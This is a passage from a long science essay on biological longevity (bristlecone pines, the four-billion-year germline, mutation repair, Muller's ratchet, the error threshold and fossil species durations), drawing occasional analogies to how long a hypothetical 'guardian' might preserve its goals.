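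The bristlecone study is the better evidence of the two because it covers nearly the whole known lifespan of its species. Together, the two studies make fast ageing unlikely, but they can't distinguish very slow ageing from none. The word "immortal" has probably made the two sides seem to disagree more than they do, since a tree that never aged would still die eventually from some other cause.

### How a bristlecone survives damage

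A tree grows as a collection of repeated parts, such as branches and needles, and can survive losing any one of them, whereas an animal usually dies if it loses its heart or its head. Biologists call this modular growth. The parts come from groups of stem cells called meristems. In old trees, frost, lightning or wind has usually damaged the meristem at the top, so the tree has stopped getting taller. The cambium still thickens the trunk, and dormant meristems in lower buds can grow into new branches.

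Bristlecones also limit how far damage spreads. Their water-carrying tissue runs in sectors, so each large root mainly supplies the part of the trunk and crown above it. If erosion exposes and kills a root, the sector it supplies dies, but the others keep working. Many ancient bristlecones are mostly bare dead wood, with one strip of living bark connecting a few roots to a few branches.

The dead wood that holds up a bristlecone is dense and full of resin, which keeps out the fungi that rot other trees. The Gymnosperm Database's *Pinus longaeva* page describes wood that hardly decays and instead wears away over centuries under windblown ice and sand. Slow growth also helps, since narrow rings tend to make dense wood. The needles can stay on the tree for 50 years, so a bristlecone can get through bad years without growing a full new set.

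Biologists know less about the genes behind these traits. Neale and colleagues tested two popular ideas and found no strong evidence for either. The first was that long-lived trees carry more disease-resistance genes, but their bristlecone had 403 complete genes of the main type, while loblolly pine, a much shorter-lived species, had 954. The second was that long-lived trees have longer telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, but the loblolly's were about twice as long as the bristlecone's. The telomere comparison is weak because it used one tree per species, and the loblolly was eight years old while the bristlecone was about 2,500. An earlier study of bristlecones between 20 and 3,500 years old found longer telomeres in the older trees.

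### Mutations in old trees

Somatic mutations, which are changes to the DNA of body cells, are the most obvious threat to a body that keeps growing for 5,000 years. Cells make occasional errors when they copy their DNA to divide. Sexual reproduction can separate good genes from bad ones, but this doesn't happen as a tree's branches grow. In theory, errors accumulate until the cells no longer work, which biologists call mutational meltdown.

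The danger depends on how often the cells divide, which a tree's age in years predicts poorly. *Mechanism Behind Extreme Longevity in Some Plants* (Grens, 2016) describes a University of Bern experiment on thale cress and tomato, which found that only a few cell divisions separate the meristem at the top of the plant from the ones that form branches. Each new branch can therefore start from cells that have copied their DNA relatively few times. According to an article by Munné-Bosch, cited in Williams's *Limits to tree growth and longevity*, spreading growth over many meristems also reduces the build-up at any one of them. It is a guess that bristlecones work the same way, since thale cress and tomatoes are small plants that live for months. The Bern team's abstract, which appears in Fight Aging!'s *Progress in Understanding Plant Longevity is Interesting* (2016), adds that disease or structural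 damage limits a tree's life more often than genetic ageing does.

The evidence from old trees themselves is thin. Lanner and Connor found no more apparent mutations in old bristlecones than in young ones, but they examined pollen and seeds, which reveal only the mutations that visibly affect them. Older clones of quaking aspen, a tree that spreads by sending up new stems from its roots, did however make fewer viable pollen grains, according to a study by Ally and others cited by Wang and colleagues. Ally's team estimated that a clone would lose its male fertility after 500 to 20,000 years. That range is too wide to tell whether a 5,000-year-old tree should have lost its own.

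The aspen result resembles what happened to hydra in captivity. A clone that spreads through its roots doesn't need working pollen to survive, so mutations that damage the pollen can build up while the trees look healthy.

### Why the oldest trees grow in harsh places

Bristlecone pines live longest in the harshest conditions. The oldest stand on cold, dry, windy slopes, often on limestone or dolomite. Neale and colleagues explain that these soils are so rocky and poor in some nutrients that other conifers and shrubs can barely grow, so bristlecones have almost no competitors. The trees stand far apart with little between them to burn, so fires are rare. The cold and dryness also limit the fungi and other organisms that cause disease and rot.

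Bristlecones are much less common where more species can grow. Hiebert and Hamrick (1984), in *An Ecological Study of Bristlecone Pine*, found ten conifer species on Utah's Markagunt Plateau, where bristlecones had a relative abundance of only 1%. Their relative abundance was high in Nevada's White Pine Range, which had four species.

Lanner argued in a later book that habitat alone doesn't explain the bristlecone's long life, because limber pine and whitebark pine grow only slightly lower down and don't live nearly as long. Limber pines can still live for 2,000 years or more, according to UC Davis' *Earth's Oldest Trees in Climate-Induced Race up the Tree Line*. A harsh mountainside therefore seems to let a tough pine live roughly two thousand years, and the bristlecone's own traits may account for much of the rest.

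### Recent deaths from drought and beetles

A place can stop protecting its trees even if the trees themselves don't change. In 2018, Constance Millar of the US Forest Service found large numbers of dead bristlecones on Telescope Peak in Death Valley National Park (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2022). Others had died in the Wah Wah Mountains of Utah. Bentz, Millar and colleagues investigated both sites and found that bark beetles had attacked trees there between 2013 and 2020 (*Great Basin bristlecone pine mortality*, 2022). Nobody had previously attributed bristlecone deaths to bark beetles.

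Both sites had warmed over the decade, and in 2020 their moisture shortage was the worst in 40 years. Drought weakens a tree's defences, and warmth helps the beetles multiply. The beetles lay eggs under the bark, and the larvae eat through the living tissue around the whole trunk. Barbara Bentz, who led the study, compared the effect to cutting around the tree with a hatchet. The bristlecone's sectors can save a tree from damage on one side, but not when all of them are cut at once. In the earlier example of a guardian kept as four copies, an event that destroyed all four had the same effect.

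The beetles probably came from neighbouring trees. Few young beetles matured inside the bristlecones, so an outbreak can't sustain itself on bristlecones alone. But at both sites the bristlecones grew near limber or pinyon pines, in which the beetles breed well. A bristlecone on bare limestone is safer partly because it has no such neighbours. These findings are preliminary, cover two sites, and can't separate the effects of drought and beetles. Still, they show that a tree's age reflects the hazards it has already faced and may be a poor guide when its surroundings change.

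Young bristlecones may be at greater risk than old ones. Brian Smithers and his colleagues at UC Davis found very little regeneration except at the upper edge of the forest, where limber pines were taking most of the good spots. Smithers expected the established adults to cope with the changing climate, though that looks less certain after the beetle attacks. He doubted that new trees would replace them as they died. If he is right, the ancient trees could stand for centuries while their population declines towards local extinction.

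### How little a record age shows about a typical tree

Methuselah is famous because it is the oldest of a great many trees, and anyone who takes its age as typical is forgetting that selection. A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a million trees have the same constant hazard, so that they never age, and an average life of *L* years. The number expected to reach age *t* is

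*N(t)* = 1,000,000 × exp(−*t*/*L*)

Setting *N*(5,000) = 1 gives *L* = 5,000/ln(1,000,000) = 5,000/13.8, or about 360 years. A species whose members live only 360 years on average can therefore be expected to produce one 5,000-year-old.

| Age | Trees expected to reach it, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 250 years | 500,000 |
| 1,000 years | 63,000 |
| 2,000 years | 4,000 |
| 3,000 years | 250 |
| 4,000 years | 16 |
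| 5,000 years | 1 |

Half of the trees die by age 250, a twentieth of the record age. The figure of one million trees is a round number rather than a count, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. With 100,000 trees the average life would have to be about 430 years, and with ten million about 310.

The same record could also come from a species in which most adults live for 3,000 years and then wear out. The age of the oldest tree can't show which explanation is right, so it isn't evidence against ageing either. To find out whether the trees age, researchers need the ages of whole stands, like those Hiebert and Hamrick collected for three populations, and a rough idea of how many trees started out.

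Differences between sites make the record even less typical. In a hypothetical population of a million trees, 990,000 grow in ordinary places and live for 200 years on average, while 10,000 grow on sheltered limestone and average 543 years. One tree in the sheltered group should reach 5,000 years, but the chance that any of the others does is about 1 in 70,000. The record-holder would almost certainly come from the best-protected 1% of the population, while the average for all the trees would be only about 203 years.

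The same caution applies to any long-lived guardian that someone might one day cite as proof that guardians last. If a thousand guardians faced the same constant hazard, the last survivor would be expected to endure about 7.5 times as long as the average one. Even if 5,000 years were the average life of a bristlecone instead of the record, a single tree's chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 10^87.

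## The germline, a cell lineage some four billion years old

Every bristlecone pine eventually dies, but some of its pollen and seeds give rise to new trees, so a few of its cells have living descendants. The same is true of animals, though in most of them only a small group of cells can contribute to the next generation. The German biologist August Weismann based a theory of heredity on this point in 1892. He divided an animal into germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, and the soma, which does everything else and dies with the animal. Germ cells produce the soma, but what happens to the soma doesn't change what the germ cells pass on, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work.

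Weismann's distinction between germ cells and body cells doesn't apply to all living things. Plants and hydra make their reproductive cells from the same stem cells as other tissues, and in a single-celled organism one cell does both jobs. But in all of them, as in animals with a separate germline, new cells come only from existing cells, through division or, at fertilisation, through the fusion of two cells. Every ancestor of a living cell must therefore have divided or fused before it could die. This is true of a skin cell as well as an egg, though the skin cell is almost certainly the last of its line, while the egg may have descendants.

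Biologists have long wondered how the germline stays healthy. People age for decades and then, in the words of the biologist K. Adam Bohnert, "they have a baby that's brand new". Yet a cell's proteins gradually lose their shape and clump together, and a dividing cell passes the clumps on (The New York Times, 2017). Over millions of years, this damage should have ruined the germline.

### How old the chain is

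The chain goes back at least to the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, from which all known living cells descend. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimate that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago.

The researchers used a molecular clock, which estimates when related genes separated from the differences between them. Fossils or other dated evidence are needed to set the clock's rate. The clock is least reliable at the root of the tree of life, because errors add up further back in time and there is no older branch to check against. The researchers addressed this by using five pairs of genes that had duplicated before LUCA. LUCA carried both copies, so it appears twice in each tree, once on either side of the duplication, and much of the dated evidence can be used twice. Two models of how the clock's rate varies gave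 nearly the same age for LUCA, with 95% intervals that together run from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years. Across all the analyses, the range was 3.94 to 4.52 billion years.

The date depends on disputed geology. Moody and colleagues set the upper limit at the collision that formed the Moon, about 4.51 billion years ago, which would have sterilised the young Earth. Some earlier studies used a later limit, on the theory that asteroids bombarded the planet 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago and no life could have survived. Moody and colleagues reject that limit because it relies on evidence from the Moon's craters, which geologists disagree about how to interpret. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, also warns that non-living processes can affect the geological evidence for early life. Even if LUCA is a few hundred million years younger, the lineage would still be far older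 than anything else a guardian might resemble.

For most of its roughly four billion years, the lineage consisted of single-celled organisms, and a separate germline in Weismann's sense evolved late. If the cells divided once a day on average, the lineage would contain about 1.5 trillion successive divisions, each of which had to succeed for it to continue.

### Copying, repair and mobile DNA

Germ cells limit damage at several stages, starting with copying. In round textbook figures, the enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong base (one of DNA's four chemical letters) about once every 100,000 bases. They proofread each base as they add it, which removes about 99% of these errors. A second system, mismatch repair, then corrects about 99% of the rest, leaving roughly one error per billion bases copied.

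Radiation and the cell's own chemistry also damage DNA between divisions, and other enzymes cut out the damaged pieces and replace them. Human germ cells keep their DNA unusually intact. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the male germline gains single-letter mutations about ten times more slowly than nerve cells, even though mature nerve cells don't divide and the cells that make sperm divide throughout a man's life.

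These systems can partly compensate for one another. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes experiments in which populations of asexual microbes that had lost mismatch repair evolved lower mutation rates by other means. Improving one safeguard can also let the others deteriorate without visible harm, because natural selection acts on the total number of errors. Anyone who adds a safeguard to a guardian should watch for similar deterioration in the old ones.

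Another threat is mobile DNA, sequences that can copy or move themselves around the genome and sometimes land inside a gene. Animals silence many of these sequences in the germline with Piwi proteins, which carry short strands of RNA that match them. The silencing isn't perfect, and remnants of mobile DNA make up roughly half of the human genome. Worms with a defective Piwi protein become sterile. *Germ granule dysfunction is a hallmark and mirror of Piwi mutant sterility* links this sterility to the breakdown of small structures in the worms' germ cells, so mobile DNA may not be the only cause.

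### Clearing damaged proteins before fertilisation

Accurate DNA would not be enough if an egg also handed on its parent's damaged proteins. In *A lysosomal switch triggers proteostasis renewal*, Bohnert and Kenyon (2017) found out how the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* avoids this. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, but some mutants make no sperm, and their eggs contained clumps of protein. When the researchers mated the mutants with males, the clumps disappeared within an hour, before fertilisation.

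The cleaning works as follows:

1. Sperm release a hormone that reaches the nearest eggs.
2. The eggs destroy a protein called GLD-1, which had been preventing them from making a molecular pump.
3. The eggs make the pump, and it acidifies their lysosomes, the compartments in which cells digest waste.
4. The lysosomes surround the clumps and break them down.

Worms whose sperm sent the signal but couldn't fertilise an egg also had eggs free of clumps, so the signal is enough to clear them without fertilisation. In a follow-up, *A genetic screen identifies new steps in oocyte maturation that enhance proteostasis* (2021), Samaddar, Goudeau and colleagues switched off most of the worm's genes one at a time and found 81 that affect the clumps. They also saw clumps in newly formed eggs, so the clumps are a normal stage of an egg's development and don't appear only when it has waited too long.

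It is uncertain how far this applies to other animals. Bohnert and Kenyon also saw lysosomes turn acidic in maturing frog eggs, but they didn't show that the frog eggs were clearing clumps. They suggest that last-minute cleaning saves energy, since an egg may wait a long time and never meet a sperm.

Kirkwood's disposable soma theory suggests that energy may also explain why the body doesn't get the same treatment. *Proteostasis in the Male and Female Germline* reports that the worm's body becomes much worse at maintaining its proteins once reproduction starts, and that worms live longer if researchers remove their germ cells. The review describes the evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and long life as still limited.

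### Recombination and the loss of defective cells

When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the matching chromosomes it got from its two parents swap sections, a process called recombination. This distributes harmful mutations unevenly without repairing them, so some eggs and sperm get a chromosome with fewer harmful mutations than either original had, and others get one with more.

Many of the more harmful changes never produce a healthy adult. Germ cells with badly damaged DNA can kill themselves. Gartner, Milstein and colleagues showed this in *C. elegans* in *A conserved checkpoint pathway mediates DNA damage--induced apoptosis and cell cycle arrest*, and found that germ cells also die if recombination gets stuck halfway. Other defects end in miscarriage, or in offspring that die young or have few young of their own. Purifying selection is the removal of harmful changes because their carriers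 leave fewer descendants. Unlike the earlier stages, it works by losing part of each generation rather than by repairing damage.

Every child still carries new mutations. Noyes, Sui and colleagues sequenced 73 children and their parents and found an average of 95 per child (*Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, 2026). Most mutations have no effect on health, but harmful ones are much more common than helpful ones, so the germline depends on continued selection to stay as it is.

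### Worms whose germlines die out

A germline can die out when part of its upkeep is disabled. In *MRT-2 checkpoint protein is required for germline immortality and telomere replication*, Ahmed and Hodgkin (2000) looked for mutant worms with "mortal" germlines, which reproduce for several healthy generations and then become sterile. In one of the mutants, *mrt-2*, the telomeres grew shorter with each generation until chromosomes began to fuse end to end. The missing protein normally helps the worm detect damaged DNA, and apparently also helps telomerase rebuild the telomeres.

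Meier, Clejan and colleagues (2006), in *trt-1 Is the Caenorhabditis elegans Catalytic Subunit of Telomerase*, then found mutants that lacked working telomerase itself. Their telomeres lost about 125 base pairs per generation. The paper gives the length of normal worm telomeres as 2,000 to 4,000 base pairs, so a telomere of 2,000 would run out after 16 generations. That fits *Caenorhabditis elegans for research on cancer hallmarks*, which reports that such worms become sterile in 14 to 18 generations. When Meier and colleagues put a working copy of *trt-1* back into three lines, the worms were still fertile after 17 to 32 generations, while relatives without it were sterile within ten.

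At first the defect had no visible effect. The early generations had broods of normal size, and individual worms aged no faster than others. Someone who watched the line for five generations would have called it healthy, although it was already certain or nearly certain to die out. Meier and colleagues grew hundreds of these lines and all became sterile, but later researchers found a few that protected their chromosomes in another way. A lineage's hazard can therefore stay flat for a while, with no sign in its record that it is running down a fixed reserve.

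### Muller's ratchet

Telomerase counteracts wear, but a population can also deteriorate because harmful mutations arise faster than selection removes them. The geneticist Hermann Muller described one way this happens in populations that reproduce without recombination.

The members of a population with the fewest harmful mutations usually form a small group. Sooner or later, by chance, every member of that group dies childless or has only offspring with extra mutations. Without recombination, only a rare mutation that undoes an earlier one can restore the group. Otherwise the next-best group is now the best, and in time it is lost too. This process is called Muller's ratchet, and it can end in mutational meltdown.

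A standard model shows how fast the best group becomes precarious. Suppose each offspring gains *U* new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation cuts reproduction by a fraction *s*. In a population of *N*, the expected size of the best group is

*n* = *N* × exp(−*U*/*s*)

If *U* is 0.1 and *s* is 1%, then exp(−10) is about 0.000045. A population of 100,000 has only four or five members in its best group and will soon lose them. A population of a billion has about 45,000 and is much less likely to lose them all.

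Recombination lets a population escape the ratchet, because two parents with different harmful mutations can have a child with neither. Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, say that this works only if the mutation rate isn't too high. Bacteria reproduce without sex, but they pick up genes from one another, and Moody and colleagues say that most gene families have moved between lineages in this way since LUCA. A hydra clone that only buds and an aspen grove that only sends up new stems have no such escape. Both can last a long time, but the ratchet is a reason to doubt that they could last as long as the germline.

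### The error threshold

Muller's ratchet depends on bad luck in finite populations. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that even an infinitely large population can lose its best sequence if copying is too inaccurate.

Imagine a population of sequences, each *L* bases long, that reproduce by copying. The best one leaves σ times as many copies as the average of the others. If each base has a chance *u* of being wrong in the copy, the whole copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. The best sequence holds its place only if its advantage makes up for its spoiled copies:

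σ(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − *u*) is very close to *u* when *u* is small, gives the threshold:

*L* < ln(σ)/*u*

Above that length, the best sequence disappears, even though it still reproduces faster than any other. With a twofold advantage and one error per 10,000 bases, the limit is about 6,900 bases. The limit is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, so going from twofold to tenfold raises it only by a factor of 3.3. Copying ten times more accurately raises it by a factor of ten.

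*The germline mutational process in rhesus macaque* gives a consensus human rate of about 1.25 mutations per 100 million sites per generation. At that rate, with a twofold advantage, the threshold is about 55 million bases, while the human genome has roughly 3 billion. If the formula applied directly to people, selection couldn't hold the whole genome to one exact sequence. It doesn't have to, because most of those bases can change without much effect. Baehr and Call put the protein-coding part at about 36 million bases, which would fit under the threshold. The comparison is rough, since Eigen's model has no recombination and assumes a single best sequence, and some DNA outside the coding part matters too.

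Baehr and Call make a similar argument by supposing a higher mutation rate. If human cells mutated as often per division as those of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each child would have about 300 new mutations instead of about 100, with three or more in the protein-coding part of the genome. Because no human lines with rates like this exist, they infer that such lines do arise but die out. Nobody has observed this happening.

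### The drift barrier

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why, if most mutations with any effect are harmful, selection hasn't reduced the mutation rate to zero. Michael Lynch's answer, called the drift barrier, is that as copying gets more accurate, each further improvement helps less, until the benefit is so small that chance determines whether the improvement spreads.

The position of the barrier depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random fluctuation as the real one. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a variant that reduces its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction smaller than 1/(2*N*ₑ). According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, a variant that raises the mutation rate in a sexual species harms its carriers roughly as much as the extra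 mutations it causes in a single generation, because recombination soon separates it from most of the harmful mutations it has caused.

Suppose a faulty repair gene causes one extra mutation per ten children, one in 50 of those mutations is harmful, and each harmful one reduces a carrier's number of offspring by 1%. The faulty gene then lowers fitness by 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 part in 50,000. When *N*ₑ is 10,000, the barrier is 1 in 20,000, so the gene can spread by chance. When *N*ₑ is a million, the barrier is 1 in 2 million, so selection will remove the gene.

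Broad comparisons support the drift-barrier hypothesis. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates per generation fall roughly in proportion as effective population size (*N*ₑ) rises over a thousandfold range. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the same pattern in 14 species for mutations that add or delete bases. The evidence is weaker among animals. De Manuel and colleagues show that animals' mutation rates per generation nearly all lie within a tenfold range, although their generation times differ a thousandfold, and they doubt that the drift barrier explains the differences among mammals.

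There are two main objections. One is that accuracy takes energy and time. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* counts what cells spend of both on proofreading and repair, and at some point better copying may not be worth it. The other is Baehr and Call's point that biologists use mutation rates to estimate *N*ₑ in the first place. Their own model, based on genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature, accounts for about 93% of the variation in mutation rates, or 75% when tested on species left out of the fitting. But it covers only 19 species, and its four factors tend to be correlated.

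On either account, selection favoured accuracy in the germline only as far as it helped fairly recent descendants to reproduce, and never pushed towards the lowest error rate that chemistry allows. The germline's great age is a by-product, and its error rate is a poor guide to what someone could achieve by aiming for permanence.

### What purifying selection keeps

Some features of the lineage have lasted for its whole known history. Moody and colleagues list features that nearly all cells share and presumably inherited from LUCA, including the genetic code, the machinery for making proteins and the use of ATP to carry energy. A cell that lost any of these would normally die at once, without passing on the change.

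Much of the rest has changed too much to trace. The same researchers estimate that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, but could place only 399 gene families in it with reasonable confidence. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, and the method misses some genes that LUCA must have had. Even so, most of LUCA's genome is now hard to identify in its descendants.

The worm's telomerase shows how selection can keep a function while the sequence behind it changes. Meier and colleagues found that it is one of the shortest versions known, at 540 amino acids (the units that make up a protein). The enzyme normally has a tail of 150 to 200 amino acids at one end, which other species need for it to work, but the worm's tail has fewer than 30. The core is still recognisable because selection removes worms without working telomerase. Mutants that lack it die out in under 20 generations, so all the worms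 alive today descend from ones in which it worked.

Purifying selection would preserve a guardian's goal only if copies with a changed goal left fewer successors. If those copies fared just as well, as the captive hydra with changed genes did, selection would not preserve the goal, just as it does not preserve a stretch of DNA that can change without harming its carrier.

### A gigabyte stored as unselected DNA

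How fast does such a stretch change? A DNA base is one of four letters, so it can store two bits. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits and takes up 4 billion bases. The human mutation rate comes to 0.43 changes per billion sites per year, or about 0.5 in round numbers. A gigabyte of data that no selection protects, carried down a human line of descent, would therefore gain

4 billion × 0.5 per billion = 2 changes a year

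or two million in a million years. Over longer periods, new changes increasingly hit bases that have already changed, and some restore the original letter. If each base is equally likely to turn into any of the other three, the share that differs from the original after *t* years is ¾ × (1 − exp(−4*rt*/3)), where *r* is the yearly rate per base.

| Time | Changes so far | Bases that differ from the original |
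|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 2,000 | 0.00005% |
| 1 million years | 2 million | 0.05% |
| 100 million years | 200 million | 5% |
| 1 billion years | 2 billion | 36% |
| 4 billion years | 8 billion | 70% |

Two unrelated random sequences differ at 75% of their bases, so by the last row the data are almost gone. After a million years, only one base in 2,000 is wrong. If the gigabyte held plain text at one byte per letter, a page of 1,000 letters would have about two misprints and still be readable, but a computer program with that many errors probably wouldn't run. The table leaves out added and deleted bases, which were about 8% of the new mutations that Noyes and colleagues found. A single one shifts everything after it, which can garble the rest of a file unless the format has markers for realigning the data.

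The human line also changes slowly, because rates of change per generation are similar across animals and human generations are long. An animal with the human rate per generation but a new generation every year would add 50 changes a year to the same gigabyte.

Selection couldn't preserve the data either. At the human rate, each new generation adds about 50 errors to 4 billion bases, so the chance of an error-free copy is exp(−50), or about 2 in 10^22, and discarding every faulty copy would leave none. The earlier limit of 55 million bases, about 14 megabytes, is roughly the most that a line with this error rate and no recombination could keep intact if perfect copies had a twofold advantage. A digital guardian could correct its errors from a stored original, which a germline, like a hydra, lacks.

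### Most ancient lines have no descendants

The chain from LUCA to the present never broke, but this is weak evidence that a line picked in advance would survive. Moody and colleagues conclude that LUCA belonged to an established ecosystem. LUCA seems to have had an early immune system, which suggests that viruses were already attacking cells. The lineages that lived alongside it have left no known descendants. *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)* mentions a view that LUCA was the only species to survive early evolution.

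This can happen by chance, without a catastrophe or any special quality in LUCA. Suppose each cell in a population is equally likely to die or to divide in two, so the population stays about the same size on average. The chance that a given cell has any living descendants after *n* generations is approximately 2/*n*. After 1,000 generations it is 0.2%, and after a million it is two in a million. At one generation a day, a million generations take less than 3,000 years. The few lines that last have about *n*/2 living members each by then, so the population survives even though nearly all of its original lines have died out.

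A surviving line's risk of extinction falls over time, to about 1/*n* per generation by generation *n*. Unlike a new line, one that has lasted that long has usually multiplied, so all of its members would have to fail together for it to end.

We can't calculate a survival rate from the germline's record without knowing how many lines started alongside LUCA's and when each ended. We can no longer count those lines. At most, a few of their genes survive, in DNA that some of those cells may have passed to LUCA's descendants before dying out.

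## Species in the fossil record and how long they last

Many extinct species left fossils, so palaeontologists can count the species that died out as well as those that lasted, whereas nobody can count the cell lines that died out alongside LUCA's. Species therefore come closer than hydra, pines or the germline to providing a base rate for survival over a million years. Like a hydra clone, a species continues as its members die and their offspring replace them.

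### How palaeontologists measure duration

A species' duration is the time between its first and last appearance in the fossil record, so its accuracy depends on how accurately the fossil sites are dated. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, used a public database of fossil mammals covering the past 66 million years. She dated each site to the midpoint of its possible age range and measured a species' duration from its oldest site to its youngest. She excluded sites with age ranges wider than three million years, but a range close to that limit still leaves a lot of uncertainty for a species that may have lasted only one million.

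The other common measure is the extinction rate, in extinctions per million species-years. One species existing for one year is one species-year, so 10,000 species over a century make a million. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* (2020) uses a background rate of two. For the 29,400 vertebrate species it covers, this rate predicts about nine extinctions in the 150 years from 1900 to 2050. Vertebrates have lost about 543 known species since 1900, which is why estimates of the background rate leave out the recent, human-caused losses.

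If the hazard is constant, the mean duration of a species in years is one million divided by the number of extinctions per million species-years, so a rate of two gives 500,000 years. A guardian's allowance of 1.05 in 10 million per year is equivalent to about 0.1 extinctions per million species-years.

### Gaps, single finds and renamed species

Very few animals leave a fossil that anybody finds, and some species leave none. The oldest known fossil of a species therefore usually dates from after the species arose, and the youngest from before it died out. A species known from a single site gets a duration of zero. In a short list of hoofed mammals that Žliobaitė uses as an illustration, *Ammotragus*, the genus of the Barbary sheep, has a duration of zero even though it is still alive.

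These errors can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 species each have a constant one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year, and each leaves one identifiable find per million years on average while it exists. At any moment, a species is then as likely to die out before its next find as after it. About 500 species leave no finds, 250 leave one, and 250 leave two or more. The species in the last group lasted two million years on average, because long-lived species have more time to leave fossils. But the record misses about half a million years at each end, so their recorded durations average one million years, which is the true average for all 1,000 species. Including the species with single finds as zeros would halve the recorded average.

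Žliobaitė checked a more realistic version by simulating 12 million years of goat-sized species with a constant hazard. Even when only one animal in 10 trillion entered the record, the surviving data had the shape that a constant hazard produces.

The errors don't cancel if new species are especially prone to extinction. If half of all new species lasted 100,000 years on average and the other half two million, then with one find per million years, about 98% of the species with two or more finds would come from the longer-lived half. The recorded average would be nearly two million years, though the true average was 1.05 million.

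A species can also disappear from the record without dying out. When a population changes enough over time, palaeontologists give its later fossils a new name, and the old species seems to end, which is called pseudoextinction. If half of the recorded extinctions in a group were pseudoextinctions, its lines of descent would end at only half the recorded rate. The number of species in a group also depends on how finely researchers divide it, and Žliobaitė suspects that they have divided the hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) into too many.

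Someone studying extinction will want to exclude pseudoextinctions, in which a lineage survives but palaeontologists give it a new species name because its bones or shell have changed shape. It is less obvious that an estimate of how long a guardian would last should exclude them, because a guardian also fails if its goals drift. However, the rate at which palaeontologists rename species can't be used to estimate how fast a goal would drift, because it reflects changes in physical form.

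### Where the million-year figure comes from

The often-quoted figure of about a million years for how long a typical species lasts fits mammals best. Estimates in Lawton and May's book *Extinction Rates* (1995) include one million years for mammals in general and one to two million for mammals of the past 66 million years. Conservation biologists also use a round benchmark of one extinction per million species-years, which is the same figure expressed as a rate.

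Even for mammals, the estimates vary widely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil estimates of 1.8 and 0.4 extinctions per million species-years, which imply mean durations of about 560,000 years and 2.5 million years. It also cites a rate of 0.023, which would imply 43 million years, but that rate comes from the family trees of living species, where extinct branches are hard to detect, and critics have questioned the method. A million years is a reasonable round number between the two fossil estimates, but it is not a measurement.

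If species have a mean duration of a million years and a constant hazard, 37% of them reach a million years, and half are gone after 693,000. The age that 90% of them reach is

*t* = −ln(0.9) × 1,000,000 ≈ 105,000 years

so a species that lasts a million years on average has a 90% chance of lasting only about a tenth of that. Many marine species do better, on the estimates that Lawton and May collected:

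| Group | Mean duration of a species | Species that reach a million years | Age that 90% reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 1 million years | 37% | 105,000 years |
| Graptolites of the Silurian period (extinct colonial animals) | 2 million years | 61% | 211,000 years |
| Echinoderms (starfish, sea urchins and relatives) | 6 million years | 85% | 632,000 years |
| Planktonic foraminifera (single-celled, with shells) | 7 million years | 87% | 738,000 years |
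| Bivalves of the past 66 million years (clams, mussels and relatives) | 10 million years | 90% | 1.05 million years |
| Dinoflagellates (single-celled plankton) | 13 million years | 93% | 1.37 million years |

The last two groups meet the target set for a guardian, a 90% chance of lasting a million years. No individual hydra or pine comes close to it. But these species estimates are decades old and come from different methods, and some of the gap between mammals and plankton may be an artefact. Closely related mammals often have visibly different teeth, whereas two species of plankton can have almost identical shells. Palaeontologists who can't tell them apart will count them as one longer-lived species.

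### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

The percentages in the table assume that a species' risk of extinction doesn't change with age. According to *Do species age?* (2017), the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen originally expected older species to be more likely to die out, and was surprised when the fossil evidence didn't fit this.

Van Valen plotted the share of a group's members that survived to each age, using a logarithmic scale for the share. If the hazard *h* is constant, the logarithm of the share surviving to age *t* is −*ht*, so the points fall on a straight line with slope −*h*. The line bends downwards if the hazard rises with age and flattens out if it falls. In 1973 he reported that the lines were roughly straight for many groups, on land and in the sea.

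He called this the law of constant extinction. It applies within a group of species that live in similar ways, which researchers usually approximate with a single family or order. Each group has its own half-life, as each radioactive isotope does. Under the law, a badly adapted species can still be in far more danger than others in its group, as long as that danger doesn't depend on how old the species is.

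Van Valen's explanation is the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. Resources are limited, so when one species gets better at obtaining them, its competitors get less. They then adapt, and the first species loses its advantage. Van Valen wrote that "no species can ever win" and that new adversaries replace the losers.

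This explains why long experience doesn't make a species safer. Žliobaitė adds that a new competitor may be a close relative of the old species, or even its descendant. Such a competitor inherits most of what made the old species successful. If the hypothesis is right, a species' surroundings keep getting harder to survive in, but the species itself doesn't wear out as most animals do.

### How species can decline without ageing

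Later research found a pattern that seems to contradict the law. A species usually starts out rare, spreads until it reaches a single peak, and then shrinks until it dies out. A species past its peak is surely in more danger than it was when it was younger and still spreading.

In 2017, Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth offered a way to reconcile the two, which *Do species age?* explains for general readers. They argue that a species expands until it starts losing to its competitors, which can happen at any age. Competition mostly determines when a species peaks, while changes in the physical environment matter more for its extinction.

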